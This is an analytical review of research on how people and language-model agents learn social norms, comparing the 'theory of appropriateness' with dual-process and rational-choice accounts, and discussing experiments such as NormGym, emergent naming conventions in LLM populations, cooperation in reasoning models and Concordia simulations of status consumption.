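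When Li and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its success rate rose from 44% to 91%, so most of its failures came from not knowing the norm, not from being unable to follow it. The best human performance observed on each of 25 norms averaged 88%, which also shows that the task was possible, though a typical person would score lower.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also less prone to copying than the modules in *Reading the Room*. Li and colleagues tested it on eight norms it had learned perfectly, after giving all the other agents an irrelevant habit. It still succeeded every time on six, and it never mistook the habit for the norm. The test was easy because it used the model's best norms, but it shows that a strong model can sometimes tell an enforced behaviour from a merely common one.

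### Watching others teaches models little

*NormGym* is the best of the three tests of the conjecture, because the newcomer could see others being sanctioned. The newcomer's guesses improved most after it broke the norm itself, less after it saw others break it, and hardly at all after it saw others comply. Most human participants reported relying mainly on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own mistakes.

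In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly believed that agents had to keep their distance from members of other social groups. Over the next 56 steps, the other agents made 173 moves that would have broken this imaginary norm, and none was sanctioned with a red X. The model kept its belief until one of its own moves was sanctioned. It could see only the last ten steps in detail, but at about three such moves per step, those ten steps would still have contained roughly 30 counterexamples.

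These results support the conjecture only in part. The models did learn something from seeing others sanctioned, as Leibo and colleagues expect, but much less than one would expect from a theory in which newcomers learn mainly by observation. This may be because developers train chatbots on many conversations in which a user corrects the model, but on few in which the model sees strangers correct each other. If so, the weakness comes from the models' training, and people may not share it.

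Li and colleagues tried to train the ability into a small model, Qwen3-VL 4B. They had it practise on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. Training it both to choose its own moves and to judge other agents' moves worked best, raising its success rate from 0% to 14%, but it still learned almost nothing from watching others.

A newcomer can therefore learn an unwritten norm without retraining, but the ability to learn it must already be in the weights. This learning is also temporary. In *NormGym*, the community's unwritten norm became a written rule for the newcomer alone, which carried it into new situations as a sentence in its prompt. Without that sentence, the newcomer would have had to learn the norm again.

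### Groups that begin without a convention

In the studies discussed so far, the researchers chose the norm and a community already followed it. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied groups that had not yet agreed on anything. In their naming experiment, random pairs of agents gain points for choosing the same name and lose points otherwise. Anagnou and Salge count this as a norm, but under Leibo and colleagues' definitions it is a convention, because losing a point is not disapproval.

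Each agent could see only its own last five encounters, and nobody told it that it belonged to a group. Even so, with three of the four models, groups agreed on a name in about 15 rounds. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

The agents chose some names more often than others, even when a single agent with an empty memory had no measurable preference. The researchers traced the cause in Llama 3.1 70B, using only the names Q and M. An agent's first choice was Q 49% of the time and M 51% of the time. After two failed attempts, an agent that had tried M and then Q went back to M 85% of the time, while one that had tried Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time. The weights favoured M only after certain experiences, so testing a single agent with an empty memory would have missed the preference.

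Such preferences also affect how easily a few stubborn members can change an established convention. The researchers added agents that always used the other name. Depending on the model and the name, the share of these agents needed to convert the rest ranged from 2% to 67% of the group, compared with about 25% in an experiment with people. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents that initially agreed on the weaker name abandoned it even without stubborn members. Leibo and colleagues conjecture that populations tend to keep their established norms. If norms work like these names, that tendency can fail when a model's weights bias it towards a different norm.

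### Why larger groups are more predictable

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) repeated the game with eleven pairs of words and four models. To simulate large groups with less computation, they recorded how likely each model was to choose each word after every possible set of recent encounters, then had simulated agents choose with those probabilities.

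Interaction could strengthen a preference, create one or reverse it. A single Llama agent, for example, preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". The outcome also varied by model. When choosing between "her" and "his", groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her", and groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his", although single agents of all four kinds had nearly the same preferences.

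The outcome became more predictable as groups grew. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", "African" won 63% of the time at the smallest of four group sizes, and 72%, 98% and 100% at the next three. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

Chance explains the difference. In a small group, a few lucky early matches can spread one word to everybody. In a large group, such accidents cancel out, and the average behaviour follows an equation with no randomness:

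$$\frac{dw_k}{dt} = \sum_{i,j} T_{ij}^{k}\, w_i w_j - w_k$$

Here $w_k$ is the share of agents whose recent memories are of type $k$. The subtracted term represents agents who leave that type after a new encounter, and the sum represents those who enter it. $T_{ij}^{k}$ is the probability that an agent of type $i$ becomes type $k$ after meeting one of type $j$. These probabilities come from the model's choices, and therefore from its weights. If every large group starts with empty memories, the weights determine where it ends up.

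Anagnou and Salge conclude that these large groups have no norm, because their definition requires that similar groups be able to reach different outcomes. By this standard, the same model choosing between the same words can have a norm in a group of 20 but not in a group of 20,000.

Trained preferences may matter less in large groups of agents. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports how three models chose between opinions in groups of 20 to 500. In larger groups, an agent's own bias tended to weaken, while the pull of the majority stayed the same or grew. An early lead for one opinion could therefore matter even in a large group.

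These studies of names and words used copies of one model, which makes it hard to tell learning from a shared preference. If a new Qwen agent joins a large group of Qwen agents and uses "her", it may have adopted their convention or may already have had the same preference. Adding a GPT-4o agent would be a better test, because groups of GPT-4o agents settle on "his".

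## Does the distinction explain human behaviour better than its rivals?

A driver slows down outside a school. According to the theory of appropriateness, she may be following a norm that her neural network has absorbed. Many psychologists would credit a fast, intuitive system, and many economists would point to the risk of a fine or of angering parents. Most of the experiments that Leibo and colleagues cite for their theory fit these rival explanations about as well, and some have replicated poorly. Their case therefore depends heavily on the claim that their theory is simpler.

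### The two rivals

*Dual-process* theories divide thinking between a fast, automatic system and a slow, effortful one. This explains why people can behave properly while distracted and why they sometimes change their minds on reflection. The psychologist Joshua Greene applies the idea to moral judgment. He argues that the fast system is emotional and supports *deontological* judgments, which treat some acts as wrong whatever they achieve, while the slow system supports *utilitarian* judgments, which depend on outcomes, such as how many people survive.

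*Rational-choice* theories assume that people choose whatever they expect to satisfy their preferences best. A norm is then part of an *equilibrium*, a pattern of behaviour that nobody can gain by abandoning alone. Suppose four people have 100 points each and can put them into a common fund, which doubles the points and divides them equally. Someone who contributes 100 points gets only 50 back from that contribution, so each person does better by keeping the points, although all four would end up with 200 if everyone contributed. Now suppose each of the others takes 30 points from anyone who contributes nothing. Keeping the points then gains 50 but loses 90, so contributing becomes the better choice.

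This doesn't explain why anyone would accept a personal loss to punish others. Some theorists answer that people also care about fairness, and others that people punish those who fail to punish. The same reasoning can explain pointless norms, such as a taboo on a harmless food, because enough punishment can make almost any behaviour worthwhile.

Rational-choice theories do not have to assume that people calculate. In versions based on habit, people keep a running estimate, $Q$, of how well an action turns out in a given situation. A simple rule for updating it is

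$$Q_{\text{new}} = Q_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(r - Q_{\text{old}})$$

where $r$ is the latest reward and $\alpha$ sets the speed of learning. Suppose talking in a library starts at 0, each glare from another reader counts as −10, and $\alpha$ is 0.2. The estimate falls to −2 after one glare and to about −6.7 after five. The talker soon keeps quiet without thinking about it, so this rival can also explain automatic norms that people struggle to put into words.

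### Fast and slow answers from one network

Leibo and colleagues explain both fast and slow thinking with the pattern-completion network. A fast judgment is a short continuation of the text in the workspace, while a slow one is a long *chain of thought*, in which each step becomes part of the text for the next. In a 2007 paper with Philip Zelazo, coauthor William Cunningham similarly argued that quick and reflective social judgments come from the same neural network and differ in how much time and reflection people give them.

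The theory's example is a well-known puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 in total, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The tempting answer is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. In the theory, the network produces "10 cents" because it has learned a strong pattern for simple subtraction. A person who first writes down what the puzzle states has different text to continue:

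$$\text{bat} = \text{ball} + 1.00 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{bat} + \text{ball} = 1.10$$

Substituting the first equation into the second gives $2 \times \text{ball} + 1.00 = 1.10$, so the ball costs 5 cents. Each line follows easily from the one before, although few people would go straight from the question to the answer.

People who answer "10 cents" often sense that something is wrong. In a purely sequential dual-process model, the slow system detects the problem only later, so dual-process theorists have had to revise their models. Leibo and colleagues suggest that the network assigns substantial probability to each of two incompatible answers, and that people experience this uncertainty as conflict. The uncertainty would be about 0.29 bits if the probabilities were 95% and 5%, but 0.97 bits, close to the maximum of 1, if they were 60% and 40%. On this account, thinking for longer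 is a learned response to uncertainty and doesn't require a second system.

A distracting task, such as rehearsing digits, keeps putting its own content into the workspace and breaks the chain. Suppose the task has a 5% chance of interrupting each step. A one-step answer would survive 95% of the time, but a 20-step chain only 36%. This is why Leibo and colleagues expect distraction to interfere with explicit norms more than implicit ones.

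The length of a chain of reasoning does not reliably show which kind of norm is at work. Leibo and colleagues accept that practice can make a long chain automatic. A new rule may also need only one step, as when a card player has just learned that a seven reverses the direction of play. Distraction therefore tests how fragile a line of thought is, and only indirectly tests whether it depends on the context or the weights.

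### Judging dilemmas while distracted

Leibo and colleagues cite a 2008 experiment by Greene and colleagues as evidence that distraction leaves intuitive judgments intact. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (Quinlan and Cohen, 2025) reviews this experiment and later attempts to test the same idea. In the 2008 experiment, people read moral dilemmas, such as the one about pushing a man off a bridge to save five others. In one condition, they also had to press a key whenever a 5 appeared among digits scrolling across the screen. The distraction slowed people who approved of the sacrifice but not those who rejected it, and it did not change how many approved.

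The slower responses fit a slow second system just as well as a long chain that gets interrupted and then resumes. Later results are mixed. *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* reports that neither distraction nor time pressure had a general effect on moral judgments. People gave utilitarian answers to 48.6% of dilemmas when they had to hurry and 45.3% when they had to wait. Quinlan and Cohen argue that a null result from more than 1,400 people cannot be due to a small sample. Their argument is more convincing for time pressure than for distraction, because only 311 of the participants were in the distraction experiment.

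*Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* cites other researchers' findings that memorising digits or patterns of dots reduces utilitarian choices, but describes the question as still open. In one of the dot experiments, by Bastien Trémolière and Jean-François Bonnefon, a heavier memory load made people less willing to sacrifice one person to save five, but not to save 500, perhaps because saving 500 people seems right without much thought.

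Another method is to ask people for their first reaction and then for a considered answer. Quinlan and Cohen describe a study in which both answers were utilitarian in about 74% of pairs, and the answer changed from deontological to utilitarian in only about 11%. Most people who ended with a utilitarian judgment had therefore started with one.

This is a bigger problem for Greene's theory than for Leibo's. Greene's theory ties utilitarian judgments to slow thinking, whereas the theory of appropriateness allows any judgment to be fast if the network has learned it well. But that flexibility also means the dilemmas do little to support Leibo's theory. If distraction changes the judgment, Leibo's group can say that it interrupted a chain of thought, and if it doesn't, that the judgment had already consolidated.

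Quinlan and Cohen make a similar complaint about dual-process theory. When an experiment doesn't find what the theory predicts, the theory's supporters can say that the dilemma did not trigger the emotional process. Quinlan and Cohen also object to inferring how people reasoned from what they chose. If half the participants approve of a sacrifice, half may have reasoned about outcomes, or everyone may have guessed. A researcher who treats quick answers as the product of implicit norms makes the same kind of inference.

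Leibo and colleagues also rely on Gutierrez and Giner-Sorolla's study, in which distraction removed people's rationalisations but not their judgments. They infer that the judgments came from implicit norms, but a dual-process theorist could equally attribute the judgments to the fast system and the rationalisations to the slow one.

### Why more thought can produce more bias

If slow thinking existed mainly to correct the mistakes of fast thinking, people who were better at it should be less biased. Leibo and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Dan Kahan and colleagues as evidence that this is not always so. Participants saw a two-by-two table of results from an invented study, which was about a skin cream for some and about whether a gun ban had reduced crime for others. The results seemed to support one conclusion at a glance, but a calculation supported the opposite.

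Suppose crime fell in 200 of 300 cities with a ban and in 80 of 100 cities without one. The larger count, 200, makes the ban look effective, but crime fell in 67% of the cities with a ban and 80% of those without. According to Leibo and colleagues, political loyalty made people worse at this kind of calculation when they disliked the result, and mathematical skill could make it easier to explain the result away.

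To show how this might happen, they wrote out a chain of thought for a supporter of gun control. She first notices the larger count, which fits her beliefs. She then calculates the proportions, finds that they point the other way, and suspects a mistake. She reasons that cities without a ban were probably different to begin with, so the proportions are not a fair comparison, and concludes that the ban worked. Her political identity was in the workspace from the start and made each step more likely.

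This is a plausible account of how skill can increase bias, which a simple dual-process theory cannot explain. Her objection about the cities is a good one. The bias lies in raising it only when the result is unwelcome, and then trusting the raw count, which has the same flaw. But Leibo and colleagues composed the chain themselves to fit the finding, so it shows that the theory can describe motivated reasoning, not that people reason in these steps.

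The rival theories can also describe this bias. A dual-process theorist can say that the slow system often produces justifications for conclusions the fast one has already reached. In a rational-choice account, a voter gains almost nothing by being right about gun control but may lose friends by disagreeing with them, so she has reason to look for flaws in unwelcome evidence. To separate these explanations, researchers could pay participants for correct answers. If the bias disappeared, this would suggest that people had weighed the benefits of agreeing with their group. Leibo and colleagues could still reply that the offer of money had changed the context.

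### Patients who lose their manners

Leibo and colleagues think people with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex have lost implicit norms but kept their explicit rules. They cite a 1994 study by Edmund Rolls and colleagues, in which several patients made sexually explicit comments to research staff, and one told a staff member she was much less pretty than someone else. Other researchers found that these patients have trouble distinguishing behaviour that suits strangers from behaviour that suits close friends.

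Greene explained the behaviour of similar patients differently. Quinlan and Cohen discuss a study of six people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a neighbouring and partly overlapping region. They were more willing than healthy people to approve of sacrifices such as pushing the man off the bridge. Greene argued that the damage had weakened their emotional reaction but not the reasoning that favours saving five people. A critic replied that the evidence did not support this. Leibo's group could say instead that the patients had lost an absorbed norm against pushing people.

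A rational-choice theorist could say that the patients still know how others will react but care less about it. Some of the evidence that Leibo and colleagues cite favours this view. In one brain-imaging study, after people learned a group's food preferences, part of their ventromedial prefrontal cortex began to respond to how popular a food was. We would expect this if the region helps to value things, including other people's approval.

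Researchers could put a card on the table with the words "Do not comment on anyone's appearance" and see whether the patients behave better while it is there. The card should help a lot if the patients have lost the norm from their weights but can still use the context, and less if they no longer care about disapproval. Researchers could also give them a rule for a new game, which nobody has had time to absorb, to see whether they can follow explicit rules as well as other people.

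### Are people more generous when they hurry?

In 2012, David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported that people who decided quickly were more likely to contribute in games like the common fund. They concluded that people cooperate by intuition and become more selfish when they reflect. This would fit the theory that people have absorbed a norm of cooperation, but also the theory that they cooperate out of habit because it has usually benefited them in daily life.

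Other researchers have had trouble repeating the result. According to *Is intuition really cooperative?*, a meta-analysis by Rand included 27 studies that manipulated decision time, and none of the 12 by independent groups found that time pressure increased cooperation. A 2017 replication in many laboratories, led by Samantha Bouwmeester, found no overall effect either.

Many people told to hurry miss the deadline. Leaving them out could bias the result, because those who answer in time may differ from the rest. *Is intuition really cooperative?* used a redesigned test to solve this problem and found more cooperation under time pressure. The researchers believed this was the first independent evidence for the effect.

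Experience may also matter. *Does Intuition Cause Cooperation?* reports several failed replications and notes that the effect had shrunk and then disappeared in Rand's own studies of American online workers. By April 2013, the median worker in a survey had played 10 such games. If people learn from these games that selfishness pays, their quick responses should become more selfish. Both consolidation and the formula for updating $Q$ predict this.

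The amount of time pressure could also matter. Earlier experiments let people read the instructions for as long as they liked, then gave them 10 seconds to decide. In *Rethinking spontaneous giving*, the time limit covered the instructions as well, and the pressure made people less cooperative. Their first reaction may have been selfish, or they may not have had time to understand the game.

Cone and Rand found that hurrying people made them more cooperative when they presented the game as a competition, but not when they presented it in the standard way (*Time Pressure Increases Cooperation in Competitively Framed Social Dilemmas*, 2014). They concluded that people's intuitions favour cooperation itself rather than compliance with a norm, since the norm in a competition is presumably to compete. This is a problem for Leibo's group, who expect the description of a situation to shape the quick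 response. They could reply that the weights contain a general norm of cooperation that a brief description does not override. Given the replication record, neither side should rely heavily on the finding.

### Do language models become selfish when they reason?

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, tested whether longer reasoning makes models less cooperative. They had GPT-4o play the common-fund game with three other players, one round per trial. It contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly. When it had to write five or six steps of reasoning first, cooperation fell by about 60%, and with 15 steps it contributed in 33% of trials. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again had a similar effect.

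They then compared ordinary models with *reasoning models*, designed to work through a problem before answering. The second game in the table was a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each of two players could keep 100 points or give them to the other, who would receive 200. The table shows how often the models cooperated.

| Models compared | Common fund, ordinary | Common fund, reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma, ordinary | Prisoner's dilemma, reasoning |
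|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 96% | 20% | 95% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 100% | 2% | 96% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 23% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet without and with extended thinking | 99% | 93% | 100% | 96% |

The large differences between GPT-4o and o1 cannot be due to reasoning length alone, because developers trained the two models differently. The comparison is cleaner for Claude because extended thinking is a setting on the same model, and it made only a small difference. Adding reasoning steps to GPT-4o also left the weights unchanged, but its results changed a lot. Reasoning can therefore make a model much less cooperative, but how much depends on the model.

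The effect of a reasoning chain probably also depends on what the model writes in it. In one chain that Li and Shirado describe, the fifth step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest", although the prompt had not told the model to be selfish. In the theory's terms, the model had put an economist's way of deciding into its workspace and then continued from it. A chain of the same length about what a good neighbour would do might have had the opposite effect, but Li and Shirado did not test this.

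Reasoning had mixed effects on punishment. When one player took points from another, GPT-4o paid to punish the offender in 98% of trials, while the reasoning model o1 did so in 59%. But DeepSeek's reasoning model punished slightly more than its ordinary one (100% against 95%), and Claude also punished more in this game when it reasoned.

In repeated games, groups of four GPT-4o players earned far more than groups of four o1 players. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o because it benefited from GPT-4o's contributions, but GPT-4o gradually contributed less. In groups with two of each, GPT-4o started out cooperating 95% of the time and o1 20%, and the groups ended up cooperating less than half the time. o1 became somewhat more cooperative alongside GPT-4o, so it was not simply applying a fixed rule to maximise its own points.

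Li and Shirado see a parallel with people, who they suggest give spontaneously and become greedy when they calculate. The parallel depends on the human finding, which few independent groups have reproduced. For the theory of appropriateness, the experiments show that one network can give very different answers after short and long chains of thought, but not that the same mechanism explains human choices. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, and later ones may have learned to reason differently.

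### Is pattern completion the simpler theory?

Leibo and colleagues write that their theory and theories based on reward are both "general enough to account for all the facts". They argue that theirs is preferable because it is simpler, and do not claim that it fits the data better.

They first show that pattern completion can imitate a rational chooser. If the workspace contains the sentence "The goal is to maximise profit" and a description of the situation, a powerful enough network will continue with the most profitable action, even without a built-in drive to maximise anything. They then argue that both theories need a network that supplies common sense, but only the rival also needs a reward function.

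The imitation also works in the other direction. Suppose the network gives action $a$ the probability $p(a \mid c)$ in context $c$. A rational-choice theorist can define the utility of the action as

$$u(a,c) = \log p(a \mid c)$$

and assume that people choose each action with a probability proportional to $e^{u(a,c)}$. This chooser behaves exactly like the network. The utility function explains nothing, because the theorist copied it from the behaviour. But the first imitation also assumes most of what it needs, since it relies on a network that can already solve any problem of maximisation. Neither shows which theory is simpler.

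Simplicity also depends on what one counts. A network with 8 billion weights, at 16 bits each, takes 128 billion bits to store. A theory of the common-fund game may need one number, $w$, for how much a person values a point for someone else compared with a point for herself. By contributing 100 points, she loses 50 and the others gain 150 in total, so she contributes if $150w > 50$, or $w > 1/3$. If the fund tripled the money, she would lose 25 points and the others would gain 225, so she would contribute if $w > 1/9$.

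Under this small theory, a person with a fixed $w$ cannot contribute when the fund doubles the money and refuse when it triples it. If people often did so, the theory would be wrong. The idea that people complete patterns does not rule out this behaviour, because a network could have learned almost any pattern.

Leibo's group have a good reply to the objection that their network has billions of weights. Developers train it once, on text, and researchers can use it unchanged in thousands of studies, so the weights are not fitted to each experiment. A rational chooser in everyday life would also need a great deal of knowledge, for example to recognise that a glare is a punishment. As theories of social life as a whole, the two therefore need roughly the same amount of knowledge. In a simple game, however, a rational chooser needs little of it, so the one-number theory is much simpler.

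Even with a shared network, whoever builds the model must choose the memories, how to search for relevant ones and what to ask the network, instead of choosing rewards. Small differences in wording can change the answer. Leibo and colleagues compare rational-choice theorists' additions, such as a slow process that shapes preferences, to Ptolemy's epicycles, the extra circles that ancient astronomers used to make their model fit the planets. Someone could make the same complaint about the theory's memory store, consolidation process and learned ways of deciding.

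The brain's reward system is another difficulty. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not immediately suggest a role for dopamine, whereas in theories of reward it has a well-known role in helping people learn from outcomes. They answer that their theory makes a different useful distinction, between a network that lacks knowledge and a chain of reasoning that goes wrong. That distinction may be useful, but it doesn't explain what dopamine does.

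The theory becomes testable if researchers fix the network, the memories and the questions before they see the results, because it then makes a definite prediction for each situation. A failed prediction would count against that particular model, but supporters could still keep the general theory by changing a memory or a question. Supporters of rational-choice theory can do the same if they are allowed to change the preferences after the fact.

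### Explaining preferences instead of assuming them

Leibo's main reply is that the rivals don't explain where people's values come from. In most rational-choice models, the researcher decides what people want before the model runs. Leibo argues that values aren't free parameters and that a model should show how social life produces them. In his theory, people infer their tastes from what they remember enjoying, so a taste in music can change as new memories accumulate, which a fixed utility function has trouble explaining.

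The philosopher J. L. Mackie thought that people morally approve of monogamy because they live in a monogamous society, and not the other way round. Rational-choice models usually start with the approval and derive the behaviour from it.

Leibo and colleagues also cite research on bow makers among the Hadza, a hunting people in Tanzania. Hadza bows work well and supply most of the meat in the Hadza diet. Yet expert makers did not know some of the trade-offs in bow design, and they often explained their choices with remarks such as "it is the Hadza way". This is good evidence against the idea that each maker plans the best bow from an understanding of physics. It is weaker evidence against habit-based theories, because generations of makers could have kept whatever worked without understanding why.

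Explaining preferences is an advantage of the theory of appropriateness, but the theory doesn't explain its own starting point, a network that has already absorbed a culture from its training text, including what people in that culture tend to like. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a society exists, and that their approach explains less about how culture first arose. Game theorists can show how a norm might emerge among people who start without one. The theory of appropriateness explains more about how a person in an existing society acquires her preferences.

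### Predictions that could separate the theories

Researchers could describe the same game in different ways without changing the payoffs. If people care only about their own points, a "community fund" and an "investment contest" should produce the same choices once everyone understands the rules. A network trained on text about communities and contests should respond differently to the two names. If people's choices also differed, that would count against the view that they care only about their own points, though a rational-choice theorist could still say that the name changed what people expected others to do. Asking participants to predict the others' choices, and paying them for accuracy, would help test that explanation.

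To test the theory against Greene's, researchers could train people to give either utilitarian or deontological answers to a new kind of dilemma until the answers became automatic. They would then distract everyone and, in some cases, ask for the opposite of the kind of answer they had practised. Leibo and colleagues should expect distraction to disrupt whichever answer people had practised less. Greene's theory suggests that it should mainly disrupt utilitarian answers, even after equal practice.

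A third test would involve people with damage to the hippocampus, who cannot keep new memories for long. Suppose a patient hears one song every day in pleasant company and another in unpleasant company, but remembers none of these occasions. She should gradually come to prefer the first song if the brain updates a stored estimate of value after each experience, but not if people infer their tastes from remembered experience. The theory from Leibo's group could currently accommodate either result, because it allows a person's weights to change directly with experience. The test could count against the theory only if the group ruled this out beforehand.

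## In a simulation of human norms, what belongs in the prompt and what in the weights?

A researcher who simulates a restaurant full of diners has to decide which of the diners' norms to write into a prompt and which to leave to the model's weights. Researchers usually leave shared norms to the weights and use the prompt for norms that are new or that set one person apart. This works as long as the weights hold the norms of the people being simulated. The weights may not hold those norms if the model learned mostly from other people's writing or if its developers later trained it to be a polite assistant.

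### One network for everyone

Leibo's group run their simulations in Concordia, an open-source library that Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space*. Each simulated person, or *agent*, has a memory store and uses a language model to answer the three questions about situation, identity and action. A separate program called the Game Master, after the narrator in games such as Dungeons & Dragons, simulates the world around them. An agent writes what it is trying to do, such as "Alex makes breakfast", and the Game Master works out what happens and what the other agents can see. It also tracks quantities that have to be exact, such as money, so it can block a purchase that an agent can't afford.

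The agents typically share one language model with fixed weights, so Alice and Bob behave differently mainly because they remember different things. Leibo and colleagues justify this with an assumption about real people. Everyone has a slightly different network, $p_i$, because everyone has a different history. But most of its wiring forms in early childhood, while people learn their first language, and it changes only slowly in adults. Adults with the same culture and language should therefore continue the same text, $c$, in nearly the same way, and their average can stand in for any one of them:

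$$p(\cdot \mid c) = \mathbb{E}_i\, p_i(\cdot \mid c)$$

A model trained on enough of the culture's writing then stands in for this average. Leibo and colleagues limit the assumption to customary situations and to questions that don't depend on what a particular person has learned from her own life.

When people differ in whether they follow a norm, a model that has learned only the average can predict a group's behavior correctly and still be wrong about each person. Suppose 80% of adults in a town always tip and 20% never do. If all the simulated agents share a network that has learned this average, each agent tips 80% of the time, and the simulation predicts one evening's total correctly. Over two independent evenings, it predicts that 64% of people tip twice, 32% once and 4% not at all, although nobody in the town tips only once. The researcher can fix this by adding memories of always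 or never tipping to each agent's prompt. An unwritten norm therefore belongs partly in the prompt when people differ in whether they follow it.

The assumption is weaker still for minorities. Their customs make up a small share of the training text, so the network gives them a low probability unless something in the prompt points to them. Adding a custom to an agent's memories helps, but the agent then follows it only when it retrieves the memory, whereas a real member of the minority follows it without thinking. Simulations of other countries have a similar problem, since models that lack information about a country tend to recommend the manners of English-speaking professionals.

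### How a doll became a status symbol

In *A Generative Model of Conspicuous Consumption and Status Signaling*, Cross, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) used Concordia to study why people want goods that show off their status. Several of these researchers, including Leibo, also wrote the theory of appropriateness. They created 50 agents from Los Angeles, each with its own background and memories, and ran them all on Gemma 3 27B. Poor agents had about $500 on average and rich ones more than $100,000.

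The agents traded for five rounds on each of five simulated days. The market sold food, gadgets, clothing and accessories, from street tacos to Rolex watches. The Game Master told agents without food that they were starving and sick, which gave them a reason to buy necessities too.

In the main condition, the agents then went on first dates. The Game Master described the place and one thing each agent was wearing, and the couple talked for 80 turns. The next day, they returned to the market with their memories of the date. In the comparison condition, the agents only traded. A third version added events such as a day at work but no dates, and the agents behaved much as they had when they only traded.

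Cross and colleagues also repeated the experiment with invented brands, such as the "Auric Meridian Watch", and with prices that could not rise. The table shows how much of the agents' buying and bidding went to status goods.

| Condition | Share of purchases | Share of bids |
|---|---|---|
| Real brands, trading only | 21% | 12% |
| Real brands, with dates | 35% | 31% |
| Real brands, with dates and fixed prices | 48% | 45% |
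| Invented brands, trading only | 18% | 19% |
| Invented brands, with dates | 29% | 33% |

The dates roughly doubled the odds that a purchase was a status good, whether the brands were real or invented. They multiplied the odds for bids by 3.3 with real brands and by 2.1 with invented ones. What the model had learned about Chanel and Rolex may therefore explain part of the bidding, but the agents also shifted toward status goods without famous names.

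One item in the market was the Labubu, a collectible doll that became an international craze in 2025 and was not well known before the model's training data ended. Its price rose sharply in a run with dates and stayed low in a run without them. *Elasticity* is the percentage change in purchases when the price rises by 1%. It was −3.08 for food and −4.22 for gadgets, but +1.45 for the doll, so agents bought more dolls as the price rose. Economists call such a product a *Veblen good*. The doll was an exception even among status goods, since the elasticity for better clothing and accessories as a whole was −6.64. In a market with many products, one positive result could be due to chance.

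### What the prompts supplied

The researchers specified the agents' backgrounds and cash, the advertisements, the descriptions of clothes and the questions the agents asked themselves. They did not instruct the agents to discuss their possessions. The weights supplied the knowledge that people on a date may admire each other's clothes, that "nice blue blazer" expresses approval, and that people draw conclusions about someone who owns an expensive watch. Memories of the dates then connected this general knowledge to particular goods.

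The invented brands remove only part of what the model learned in training. Their descriptions and prices were like the originals', so an agent could recognise a luxury handbag without having heard of the maker. Cross and colleagues accept this, and argue that once the agents have a general idea of a status symbol, an arbitrary object can become one.

They are less convincing about why the dates had an effect. In their account, agents see what others wear and come to want it themselves. But someone with a date tomorrow has a reason to buy a good jacket even if she has never noticed anyone else's. To separate the two explanations, researchers could send agents on dates where the Game Master describes only the restaurant. If the agents still bought more status goods, having a date would explain more of the effect than seeing what others wear.

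The fixed-price result shows that demand does not require a *rising* price. It does not establish Cross and colleagues' inference that social exposure creates the demand and the high price does not. The watches still cost far more than tacos, so the agents could have wanted them partly because they were expensive. The agents may also have bought more in this condition because the goods stayed cheaper.

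Another experiment gives clearer evidence of what the prompt can do. On the sixth day, Cross and colleagues introduced new goods and "influencer" agents, whose prompts told them to dismiss mainstream luxury as inauthentic and to praise either hipster or streetwear items. In one run with hipster influencers, a vintage film camera attracted 54 bids on the tenth day and sold for between $3,150 and $6,100. With streetwear influencers, demand for hipster goods stayed flat. The weights were the same both times, so they cannot explain the difference. However, the Chanel handbag kept a price of $2,000 to $3,900 despite the criticism, perhaps because the agents still had older memories of people admiring it.

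Dates also affected choices unrelated to shopping. Agents shared a politically charged video 42% of the time when they had a social life and 29% when they did not. They chose a large public donation over a small anonymous one or none 35% of the time with a social life and 26% without one.

These results fit what economists and psychologists already believed. Vezhnevets and colleagues rank consistency with earlier theory as the weakest kind of support for a simulation, below observations, controlled experiments and success in real life. The Labubu result is somewhat stronger evidence because the craze came after most of the training data. Cross and colleagues leave the strongest test, forecasting behaviour that nobody has seen yet, to future work.

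### When everyone talks like an assistant

The simulated dates contained a surprising amount of social criticism. A language model that rated the conversations found fashion in 85.6% of them, but the most frequent themes were authenticity, psychology and the failings of society. One agent talked about "late-stage capitalism" and the "commodification of experience". Cross and colleagues interpret such criticism as a subtle way for agents to signal taste by setting themselves apart from mindless consumers.

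It could also be a habit of the shared model. In one published exchange, a man called Ulysses begins three turns in a row with "Indeed", and his date, Lily, begins each of her replies with "That's" and in two of them compliments him on what he has said. Chatbots often respond to users this way because developers train them to be agreeable. When every agent shares such a habit, a researcher can easily mistake it for a norm the group has developed.

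Telling the agents to be blunt would change their tone, but it would also add a rule that real people on a date don't have. A better check is to run the same scene on a model from another company. If the social criticism disappears but the demand for handbags remains, the criticism probably came from the first model's training.

### Kerala and Los Angeles

Cross and colleagues also created agents from Kerala, in southern India, and compared their choices with those of the agents from Los Angeles. The Kerala agents overwhelmingly ordered coffee with cow's milk, which agrees with a survey of coffee drinkers in India. The Los Angeles agents preferred oat milk or black coffee. When both groups chose a colour for their social media banners, more than 70% of the choices in Kerala were green, while those in Los Angeles were much more varied. Dates made green more popular in both groups.

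Both groups used the same weights, although the theory assumes a common network only for people who share a culture and language. By that reasoning, someone who grew up in Kerala should have a different network. The simulation replaced that network with a description of the person, so the agents did what the model associates with people described that way. That association seems accurate for coffee, but the preference for green might reflect real taste in Kerala or come from travel writing about the landscape.

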